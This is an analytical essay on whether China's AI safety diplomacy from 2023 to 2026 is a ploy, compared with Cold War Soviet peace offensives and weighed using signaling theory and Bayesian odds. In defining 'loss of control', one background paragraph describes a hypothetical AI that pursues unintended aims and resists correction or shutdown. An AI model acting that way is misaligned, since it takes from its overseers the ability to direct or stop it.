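# Is China's AI safety diplomacy a ploy? What Cold War peace offensives suggest

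## Background: Cold War peace offensives and China's AI diplomacy

Since 2023 the Chinese government has publicly warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed international bodies to govern it and signed declarations on its risks. Some American officials and analysts see this diplomacy as a tactic to slow the United States, gain access to American technology or set the global rules for AI. Chinese officials and state media are just as suspicious of Americans who want to slow AI down. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

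Governments had a similar argument about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when Western officials complained of Soviet "peace offensives". A peace offensive is a state's public campaign for peace or disarmament that its rival believes is meant to weaken the rival's defenses or alliances. The rival may be wrong, and a government can run such a campaign for advantage while still fearing the weapon it campaigns against.

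### The Stockholm Appeal of 1950

In March 1950, about 120 delegates of an international peace movement met in Stockholm and launched a petition against the atomic bomb. Acting Secretary of State James Webb (1950) sent a cable about the petition that September, and the published version of the cable includes the petition's text. Signers demanded "unconditional prohibition of the atomic weapon" and strict international control to enforce the ban. They also said they would consider the first government to use the bomb a war criminal.

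The organizers belonged to what became the World Peace Council. In *Bellicose peace*, the historian Elisabeth Forster (2018) traces the council to a Polish attempt in 1948 to revive the peace movement of the 1930s, an effort the Soviet Union soon sponsored. The council's president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist and Nobel laureate in chemistry. National committees collected the signatures. China's foreign ministry closely controlled the Chinese committee, and Premier Zhou Enlai told its delegates how to raise particular topics abroad.

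By August 1950 the organizers claimed 273,470,566 signatures. The House Committee on Un-American Activities, a body of the US Congress that investigated communist influence, reprinted Joliot-Curie's breakdown by country in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (1951). A selection:

| Country | Population (millions) | Claimed signers (millions) | Share |
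|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 193.0 | 115.3 | 60% |
| Poland | 24.5 | 18.0 | 73% |
| East Germany | 18.5 | 17.0 | 92% |
| China | 463.0 | 44.0 | 10% |
| Italy | 46.0 | 14.6 | 32% |
| France | 41.2 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Great Britain | 50.5 | 0.8 | 2% |
| United States | 150.0 | 1.35 | 1% |

By November the claimed total had reached 500,049,217 signatures, of which China supplied 225 million. Forster shows that the Chinese Communist Party set a quota of 30 million in May and raised it to 200 million in August. In September, with the count at about 119 million, the leadership told every locality to meet its quota in October. Some people signed twice, and the People's Daily let illiterate peasants sign by proxy. In Poland, according to the Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*, committee members visited every apartment and farmhouse in groups of two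 or three, and nearly all adults signed.

Signature counts gathered this way are better evidence of the Party's reach than of public opinion. The French and Italian counts are harder to dismiss, even allowing for exaggeration, because neither government was pressing its citizens to sign.

The United States had 299 warheads in 1950, by the U.S. Department of Energy's declassified count, and estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about five. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949. A ban would have taken away the main military advantage of the United States, but it would have had very little effect on Soviet strength because it didn't limit the large Soviet army. The American Federation of Labor objected that the petition "singles out only one weapon", the one in which the United States led.

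Critics had other grounds for suspicion. The Soviet Union was blocking a United Nations plan for atomic control that would have opened its plants to foreign inspectors, which made the Appeal's demand for "strict international control" look hollow. At the Stockholm meeting, speakers praised dockers in Western Europe who refused to unload arms. One speaker urged workers to refuse to produce war material "in all capitalist countries", and the House Committee on Un-American Activities noted that nobody proposed the same for the Soviet bloc. The committee also argued that the Appeal must have been a smoke screen because it came three months before North Korea invaded the South. The timing alone cannot establish that, and the speeches are stronger evidence of a wish to weaken the West.

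Western leaders already considered the Soviet peace campaign insincere before the invasion. Three days before it, Secretary of State Dean Acheson called Soviet peace talk a "Trojan dove" in a speech reported in the Gisborne Herald's *Soviet "Peace" Talk Is "Trojan Dove"* (1950). In November the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, called the movement's next congress, planned for Sheffield, a "bogus forum of peace". His government turned away so many foreign delegates that the organizers moved the event to Warsaw. The Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* quotes the official American view that the Appeal was "a propaganda trick".

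The State Department was less comfortable in private. Webb worried that Soviet diplomats would bring a "more balanced and attractive version" to the United Nations and that friendly delegations would struggle to vote against it. He considered rejecting it outright or offering a counter-proposal, but his staff had not managed to draft a suitable one.

People who signed the petition or helped with it also came under suspicion. In February 1951 a federal grand jury indicted W. E. B. Du Bois, the 82-year-old Black historian who chaired the American petition office, for failing to register as a foreign agent. A judge acquitted him that November.

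Forster argues that China's leaders wanted the petition to teach the population which bloc the country now belonged to, and to win China standing among its allies. She says little about disarming America. A Party directive of May 1950 told propagandists to say that they opposed "aggressive war", a category that excluded the planned conquest of Taiwan, and to avoid saying that they opposed war in general. Yet reports from one Shanghai district record residents who signed because they feared the bomb, and one who said, "We oppose any war." Some of the district's canvassers asked whether the real objection was that China had no bomb. The petition thus reflected both calculation by the leadership and real fear among the signers, and a reader in Washington could not easily tell how much there was of each.

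### China's AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

- 18 October 2023: President Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing.
- 1 November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- 14 May 2024: Chinese and American officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 1 July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.
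- 16 November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden agree in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- 11 February 2025: China signs the declaration of the Paris AI summit; the United States and Britain do not.
- 26 July 2025: Premier Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
- 1 November 2025: Xi promotes the proposed organization to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.
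- July 2026: Shanghai again hosts the World AI Conference.
- 14 September 2026: China's foreign ministry criticizes Amodei's essay and warns against "fearmongering", as ABC News reports.
- 15 September 2026: Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, calls at a Beijing security forum for more dialogue on AI.
- Late September 2026: Xi and President Donald Trump plan to meet in Washington, with AI governance expected on the agenda.

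### Who is ahead in AI

A country that is behind in AI has reason to want the leader to slow down, while the leader can gain from rules that preserve every country's current position. Guessing at China's motive therefore requires an estimate of how far behind or ahead it is, and the published estimates seem at first to contradict each other.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which merges many tests into one index, found however that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range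 of four to 14 months. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, put the lag at "several months or more".

Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. A lead of a few percent in a test score can correspond to months of work, and different tests reward different abilities. "Months behind" is also ambiguous. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap. If a Chinese laboratory matches in August what an American one could do in January, it is seven months behind by that measure, but it could need a year to reach the American laboratory's August level if it is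 short of chips.

The newest figure, with data to May 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap on Epoch's index averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so this roughly approximates the national gap. Laboratories in both countries have released better models since. The United States probably leads by some months, which is too little for either side to feel safe.

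The American lead in resources looks wider. Stanford counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, along with $285.9 billion of private American investment, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China led in research publications and robots. But American companies have better chips and a fast-growing stock of data centers, which give them more of the computing power needed to train and run large models.

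The two countries may not want the same thing. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes several organizations on each side working near the frontier under "divergent national strategies". Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. If he is right, China would lose less from a slowdown at the frontier than the United States would, so a Chinese offer to slow down would be weaker evidence of fear.

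The comparison with 1950 is limited because China is closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons. The United States had about sixty warheads for every Soviet one in 1950, while American companies today choose to use Chinese AI models.

### Export controls, loss of control, pacing and anquan

Export controls are American limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department imposed the first broad set in October 2022. Washington has since tightened some rules and relaxed others. In December 2025, Trump said he would let the American chip designer Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. The most advanced chips remained off limits in September 2026, according to ABC News. Loosening the controls is an obvious request for Beijing to make in any negotiation. The controls also affect how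 Beijing interprets American warnings about AI's dangers, and it accuses Washington of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. People who worry about it imagine a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and resists correction or shutdown. It differs from misuse, where a person directs the system toward harm. The distinction matters for diplomacy because a system that nobody controls would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so a government could fear loss of control for entirely selfish reasons.

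Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable AI models without stopping it. A country that paces alone risks losing its lead, so proposals for pacing soon raise the question of what China would do. Amodei wrote in his essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to hold back China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions. An American reader may consider that combination prudent, but the Global Times saw "containment provisions" in it.

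Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and loss of control, and "security" for hacking, theft and national defense. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean any of these, or the political security of Communist Party rule, which Beijing counts as part of national security. An English translation that uses "AI safety" may therefore overstate China's concern about loss of control, and one that uses only "AI security" may hide it.

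A stated fear is a government's public expression of fear of a catastrophe, whether or not it is sincere. In 1950 the State Department had to judge one from the Soviet Union, which had far fewer atomic bombs than the United States and much to gain from a ban on them. American officials reading Chinese statements about AI now face a similar problem, as do Chinese officials reading Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Both have to decide what they can infer when a rival says it is afraid.

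## The claim that China's AI safety diplomacy is a ploy

People who call China's AI safety diplomacy a ploy disagree about its purpose. Some think Beijing wants the United States to slow down. Others think it wants American chips and know-how, and still others think it wants to write the rules that other countries will adopt. Each accusation needs different evidence, and pursuing one of these aims would sometimes undermine another.

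### Slowing the United States down

On 14 September 2026 President Trump responded to calls for more AI oversight from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk by writing that the danger of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks earlier he had claimed that China "could not be happier" about local opposition to data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says communities that reject data centers*).

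Trump said in a September post that China gains from the opposition to AI. He did not make the much stronger claim that China organized it. Beijing would benefit from an American slowdown whatever the cause, including a dispute over electricity bills in Virginia.

Other opponents of a pause also argue that it would benefit China, but do not accuse Beijing of promoting one. Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, argues in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that Americans would use just as much AI during a pause, but more of it would be Chinese. He also asks why China would agree to a pause, so he assumes that it would dislike one that bound both countries. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes a treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because four more countries have acquired the bomb since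 that treaty took effect. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of American billionaires.

Others do accuse Beijing of acting. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that China was trying to influence American opinion on data centers because it wanted to "kneecap our processing power". Edward Owen, a former analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the clearest argument in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (2026). He reasons that Beijing knows the United States is ahead and knows that an American slowdown would narrow the gap. It subsidizes its own data centers while Chinese scholars with government ties recommend restraint in Washington, which for Owen "cannot help but raise questions about their sincerity". (He also alleges covert Chinese support for the opposition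 to data centers, which is a separate matter from diplomacy.)

Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026) that China is "exporting the doomer playbook". He writes that Chinese state media tell Americans that data centers use too much energy, while Chinese local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centers that use domestic chips. He adds that China's data center capacity is on course to nearly double by 2030.

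The contrast between what China builds and what its scholars recommend is weak evidence of insincerity. Amodei and Altman also warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, and a company or country that fears a technology may also fear that a rival will build it first. Leamer's examples concern electricity prices, while China's safety diplomacy concerns misuse, accidents and loss of control. A state newspaper can exploit American anger about power bills without revealing much about whether Chinese leaders fear AI.

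Beijing's behavior in September fits poorly with the accusation that it is trying to frighten Americans into stopping AI development. The heads of two leading American laboratories were asking for a slowdown, which gave China an excellent chance to encourage one. Its foreign ministry instead dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" on the day of Trump's post. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) described both leaders as uninterested or even antagonistic. The ministry's reaction doesn't settle the question, because it had a separate reason to object, which was that Amodei wanted to keep the chip restrictions.

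Trump's own position has since shifted. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

### Getting chips and technology

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He wrote it before the American and Chinese presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has dealt with Chinese officials on AI. He led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, and in the first Trump administration he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

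McGuire says China is eight months behind the United States and believes it can close the gap. He argues that its leaders therefore worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development, and McGuire says Chinese diplomats used the 2024 talks to complain about them.

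McGuire also draws on the history of arms control. Chinese military strategists have described it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. He expects no meaningful agreement on AI while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

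His remedy is "maximum pressure". The United States would close the loopholes in its export controls, extend its lead to 18 or 24 months and keep chips off the agenda of any safety talks. He predicts that if China were that far behind, it would see limits on American AI as in its own interest and be more likely to keep an agreement.

McGuire's claim is about priorities, so evidence that Chinese officials are afraid of AI would not refute it. He accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists. His case is weaker where he infers China's motives from its complaints about chips. Diplomats raise their government's largest grievance at almost any meeting, and a complaint about export controls shows that China wants them lifted without showing that its interest in safety is a pretext. Tighter controls would also make chips more urgent for Beijing, so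 for some time his policy could produce more of the complaints he objects to.

### Writing the rules

The third accusation is that China uses AI diplomacy to gain influence in the rest of the world. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, calls China's efforts "largely self-serving" and warns that its rules would ignore human and political rights. The article appeared after Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi called for openness, human control of AI and a larger role for the United Nations. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and AI centers run jointly with regional blocs such as the African Union. The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Malaysia, had signed up as founders of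 the World AI Cooperation Organization.

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute explain how such rules could help Chinese companies. One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, which in practice includes facts the Communist Party dislikes. If another country copied this standard, Chinese models would already comply, but an American company would have to build a separate version, censor its product or leave the market.

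Wong and Fedasiuk describe several ways the rules could spread. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025. Since 2017, Chinese firms have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. A government that buys Chinese equipment may find it convenient to adopt Chinese rules too. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* compares the supply of cheap Chinese models to the earlier flood of Chinese solar panels and electric cars, which set standards in practice.

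This accusation has the best support, partly because Beijing hardly hides the ambition. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay reads the proposal for a world AI organization as a sign that China intends to shape global institutions. But "ploy" suggests deception, and China is pursuing this aim in public. A government that feared AI would also want to write the rules. The United States wants to write them too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the real threat to AI safety" would be any other nation setting the global standard.

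The word *anquan* leaves more room for deception. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that a Chinese safety framework of September 2025 counts threats to "ideological safety" among AI's risks. A developing country might accept Chinese help with AI safety to prevent accidents and receive a censorship system as well. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns on similar grounds against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. However, it is uncertain whether such a ploy would succeed. The Australian article notes that China and Russia have promoted a treaty against weapons in space since 2008 but won few supporters, and Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be "more performative than substantive".

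### Where the accusations conflict

If China wants American chips, it has little reason to want an American pause on AI. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt the construction of AI data centers in the United States. Critics describe the halt as a gift to Beijing, but according to the Washington Free Beacon, the bill would also ban related exports of computing power, which McGuire says Beijing wants most.

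China also learns from American progress. McGuire accuses Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through "distillation", which means training one model on another's output. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would have less to copy. McGuire's forecast creates a further difficulty for the claim, because he expects Beijing to seek limits on American AI only once it is much further behind. By his reasoning, if China is eight months behind, it would rather catch up.

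Alarm about AI could also weaken China's appeal to developing countries, which Xi courts by presenting AI as a source of shared prosperity. These conflicts don't disprove any of the three accusations, because a large government can pursue inconsistent aims through different ministries. But they do mean that a critic cannot count every Chinese statement as evidence for all three.

| Alleged aim | What Beijing would want from Washington | What would count against the allegation |
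|---|---|---|
| Slow the United States | A pause that binds only American companies | Chinese officials disparaging American calls for a slowdown |
| Get chips and technology | Looser export controls, technical exchanges | Safety commitments that China keeps without getting either |
| Write the rules | American absence from international bodies | Chinese support for strict rules made in bodies it does not lead |

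### What the slowdown claim requires

The claim that Beijing uses safety talk to slow the United States combines three separate claims:

- Fear: Chinese leaders do not hold the fear they express.
- Aim: they express it in order to slow American AI.
- Effect: their statements could actually slow it.

People often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it proved the rest. Owen's contrast between China's building and its warnings bears on the claim about fear. Trump's remark that China is happy bears on none of them, because a government can be pleased by events it neither intended nor influenced. Someone who thinks the claim about fear is 70% likely, and each of the other two is 70% likely if those before it are true, should put the probability that all three are true at only 34%.

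One step in the chain can also be false while another remains a worry. Leaders who truly feared AI might still exaggerate to hold back a rival, and insincere statements might have no effect on anyone in Washington. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, doubts the effect. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026), she told Semafor's J. D. Capelouto that Chinese state media tend to exploit arguments already under way in the United States and were probably "riding that wave".

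### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026, Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Two of his four guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance. Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on the committee.

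Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has their full remarks. Zeng said nobody yet had a practical, scientifically supported way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from causing a catastrophe. He doubted that a "100% safe AI" was mathematically possible, but said he was not against powerful AI. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where they could cooperate. He conceded that China's regulation had "weaknesses and problems". He also wanted both countries to help poorer ones acquire AI, a regular theme of Beijing's diplomacy. Neither man asked the United States to slow down alone, endorsed a moratorium on data centers or mentioned chip controls.

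Much of the criticism came before either of them had spoken. Ahead of the event, Fox News quoted a post in which Representative Pat Harrigan stressed Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party and accused Sanders of offering China "a seat at the table". On the morning of the panel, Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security", and mentioned his Cold War visit to the Soviet Union (Crooks and Liars, 2026). Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense contractor Palantir, who said that China's leaders encourage socialist views in America to slow their rival down.

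The commentary afterward was similar. In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), the former Trump adviser Joe Grogan argued that a moratorium would help China, then questioned Sanders's loyalty, writing that "one might wonder whose side he's really on". In *Bernie the Dupe*, Jack Butler of the Wall Street Journal's opinion section made the Cold War comparison himself, likening Sanders to Henry Wallace, the former vice president who ran for president in 1948 and whom, in Butler's telling, the Soviets had fooled.

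Critics also used the same panel to support different accusations. Owen cited it as evidence that China wants to slow America down, while Wong and Fedasiuk cited it as part of China's campaign to shape global rules. What Xue said about poorer countries fits the second reading, but little in either man's remarks supports the first. The panel also can't explain Sanders's views, since he had introduced his bill a month earlier.

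The scholars' government ties do matter. Neither scholar could easily contradict Beijing on an American stage, so their words are poor evidence of what Xi privately believes. But almost any Chinese expert with influence over AI policy will have such ties. Treating the ties alone as proof of bad faith would mean dismissing almost every warning from these experts, whether or not it was sincere.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, made a more careful objection. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not work with a foreign adversary to address them. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). His reply addresses the objection to contact, but not McGuire's worry about what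 China might gain from it. On 11 May, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders asked the two governments to let top scientists "share technical information". Whether this would help China catch up depends on the information, since a test for dangerous behavior reveals less than a training method.

### Taking the statements seriously

Some researchers think Beijing means much of what it says. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo found a consistent willingness to discuss global governance since at least 2017. It cites a January 2025 speech at Davos in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people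 ignore.

Chinese officials could not have designed their 2017 position to exploit the American debate about pausing AI, which began years later, or to reverse chip controls that did not yet exist. However, wanting to take part in global governance is different from fearing a loss of control over AI, and a government that only wanted to write the rules would have held the same position just as consistently.

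Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke rely more on what China has done. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, they largely agreed with Chan that Beijing had limited interest in artificial general intelligence. They added that it was taking "meaningful steps" on safety and was eager to cooperate. Another Carnegie Endowment (2026) piece, from July, describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive in the world. Much of that regulation concerns the content models may produce, so the amount of it may not reflect how much Beijing fears a catastrophe.

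In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for slowing down and that some may read it as only the journal's view. The journal's main readers are Party members, so the article would be a roundabout way to influence Congress.

### The China threat as an argument against regulation

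Other critics question the accusers' motives. The physicist Max Tegmark, who sat on Sanders's panel, has said that American companies have found they can easily escape regulation by saying "But China!" NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, which quotes him, also reports that Leading the Future, a political fund, backs Leamer's group. The fund's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, as well as Lonsdale and Marc Andreessen's investment firm. In 2023, Andreessen said that conversations about AI policy in Washington go differently once China comes up (Fortune, 2023).

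The NonZero essay compares the attacks on Sanders's panel to McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in American public life in the 1950s. It concedes that the comparison has limits, since Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired and Americans fear China less than they came to fear Soviet communism.

These donors would lose money from strict regulation, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but does not make the claims false. Dismissing Leamer because his backers profit would repeat his own reasoning, since he dismisses Chinese warnings because Beijing would gain. The companies' leaders also take different positions. Brockman helps to fund the campaign against regulation, but in September Altman, who runs the same company, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

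## How much a rival's statement of fear can show: theory and experiments

Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that humans should stay in control of AI. He may have been worried about losing control, or he may have wanted China to look responsible. His speech is evidence that he was worried only if a worried leader would have been more likely to give it than an unworried one. Political scientists have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly for threats of war and offers of disarmament. In theory, a statement of fear should usually change an observer's opinion only a little. Psychologists have found that many people also rate a proposal lower when they hear that an adversary made it.

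### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided evidence about a state's intentions into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on convention, such as a diplomatic note or a vote for a resolution, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is behavior that observers believe is tied to what the state will do. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, describes signals as "on the cheap" and indices as requiring too much sacrifice, or being too much a part of the actor's makeup, to be a pose. Instructions that a government gives its ministries in secret are closer to an index than a speech to foreigners is. But Jervis also warned that a state can manipulate an index once it knows that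 its rival is watching for it.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is nonbinding and an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a mathematical model in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap, and that it can carry more the closer those interests are. Drivers usually believe each other's turn signals because nobody gains from a collision. The United States and China have overlapping interests in preventing loss of control and opposed interests over chips. A Chinese scientist's account of which accidents worry Beijing therefore deserves more trust than a Chinese diplomat's argument that export controls make AI less safe.

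Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* gives another reason why words alone can be informative. A threat may damage relations on many matters beyond the one in dispute. A state that cares little about the dispute has reason to avoid that damage, so making the threat shows some resolve. But China puts few of its foreign relationships at risk by saying that AI is dangerous, so its warning reveals less than a threat would.

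A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would be less willing to take than a sincere one, because it gives something up or ties the actor's hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes these two mechanisms. Leaders sink costs when they pay for something in advance, whatever happens next, as when they mobilize troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment they would suffer for breaking, usually because their own public would punish them for backing down. A government could sink costs by funding a large program of AI safety research. It could tie its hands by announcing a limit on training new AI models and letting outsiders check it.

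In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization works as both kinds of signal at once, because a state must pay for the troops whether or not it fights, and they improve its chances if it does. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible again. An expensive act is therefore better evidence than a speech, but a state can still use one to bluff.

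Tying hands also requires someone who can punish a leader for breaking a promise. Xi faces no competitive election, although other Party leaders might hold a humiliating reversal against him. American voters can punish a president, but they don't always care enough to. Trump's shift on AI between September and November 2026 gives Chinese officials some reason to doubt how firmly any American leader will stand by a statement about AI.

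Fearon mainly studied how a state shows that it is willing to fight. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), studied how a state can show that it is safe to cooperate with. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does too, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit the other's cooperation. A state can reassure its rival by making a concession that leaves itself somewhat exposed, but the concession has to be the right size.

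An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that gaining the rival's trust is worth 10 to a trustworthy state and 4 to an untrustworthy one. Both would give up something worth 2 to gain it, so that concession would not show which kind of state made it. Only the trustworthy state would give up something worth 6. Neither would give up something worth 12, so refusing to do so would not be evidence of bad faith. An American who will believe that China fears AI only after inspectors have entered every Chinese data center may be asking for a concession that even a trustworthy state would refuse.

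The example works only because trust is worth more to the trustworthy state. If an untrustworthy state expected to gain more from deceiving its rival than a trustworthy one would gain from cooperation, it would take the greater risk too. Kydd's argument holds only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

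odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the state is sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if it is insincere)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change our belief. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often insincere governments warn about AI.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a state sincerely fears the catastrophe it describes. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The state then warns the world about AI. A sincere state would do this 95% of the time, but an insincere one would do it 85% of the time, because a warning requires no sacrifice and makes a government look responsible. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. The odds rise to 0.745, so the warning raises the observer's probability from 40% to about 43%.

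Next the state does something costly, which a sincere state would do 60% of the time and an insincere one 15% of the time. The ratio is now 4, which raises the odds of sincerity to 2.98 and the probability to about 75%.

Nearly all of the change comes from the costly act, and it depends heavily on the figure of 15%. The next table changes only that figure:

| Chance that an insincere state would take the costly act | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the state is sincere |
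|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 90% |
| 15% | 4 | 75% |
| 30% | 2 | 60% |
| 45% | 1.33 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 43% |

Even a burdensome act can belong in the bottom row if the state had other reasons to take it. China's controls on what chatbots may say probably belong there, because the Communist Party would want them even if it did not fear AI.

Two observers could also agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether to trust China, because they started with different beliefs. After the warning and the original costly act, an observer who began at 10% would finish at 33%, while one who began at 70% would finish at 91%.

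If a costly act would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. With the original figures, the estimate for a state that warned about AI and then did nothing costly would fall from 43% to about 26%. A critic can therefore fairly count inaction against Beijing if Beijing had a real opportunity to act and the critic would have given it credit for acting.

Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise the probability from 40% to 67%. But officials who repeat an agreed line are not giving independent evidence, so the tenth speech may add almost nothing to the first. This limits what can be inferred from the consistency that MIRI found in Chinese statements.

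Some critics go further and treat Chinese warnings as evidence of a ploy. They are right only if an unworried government would be more likely than a worried one to issue the warning (a likelihood ratio below 1). This could be true of a particular statement, such as one that appeared only in English and only before a vote in Congress. It is hard to see why it would be true of warnings in general.

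### Sincerity and advantage

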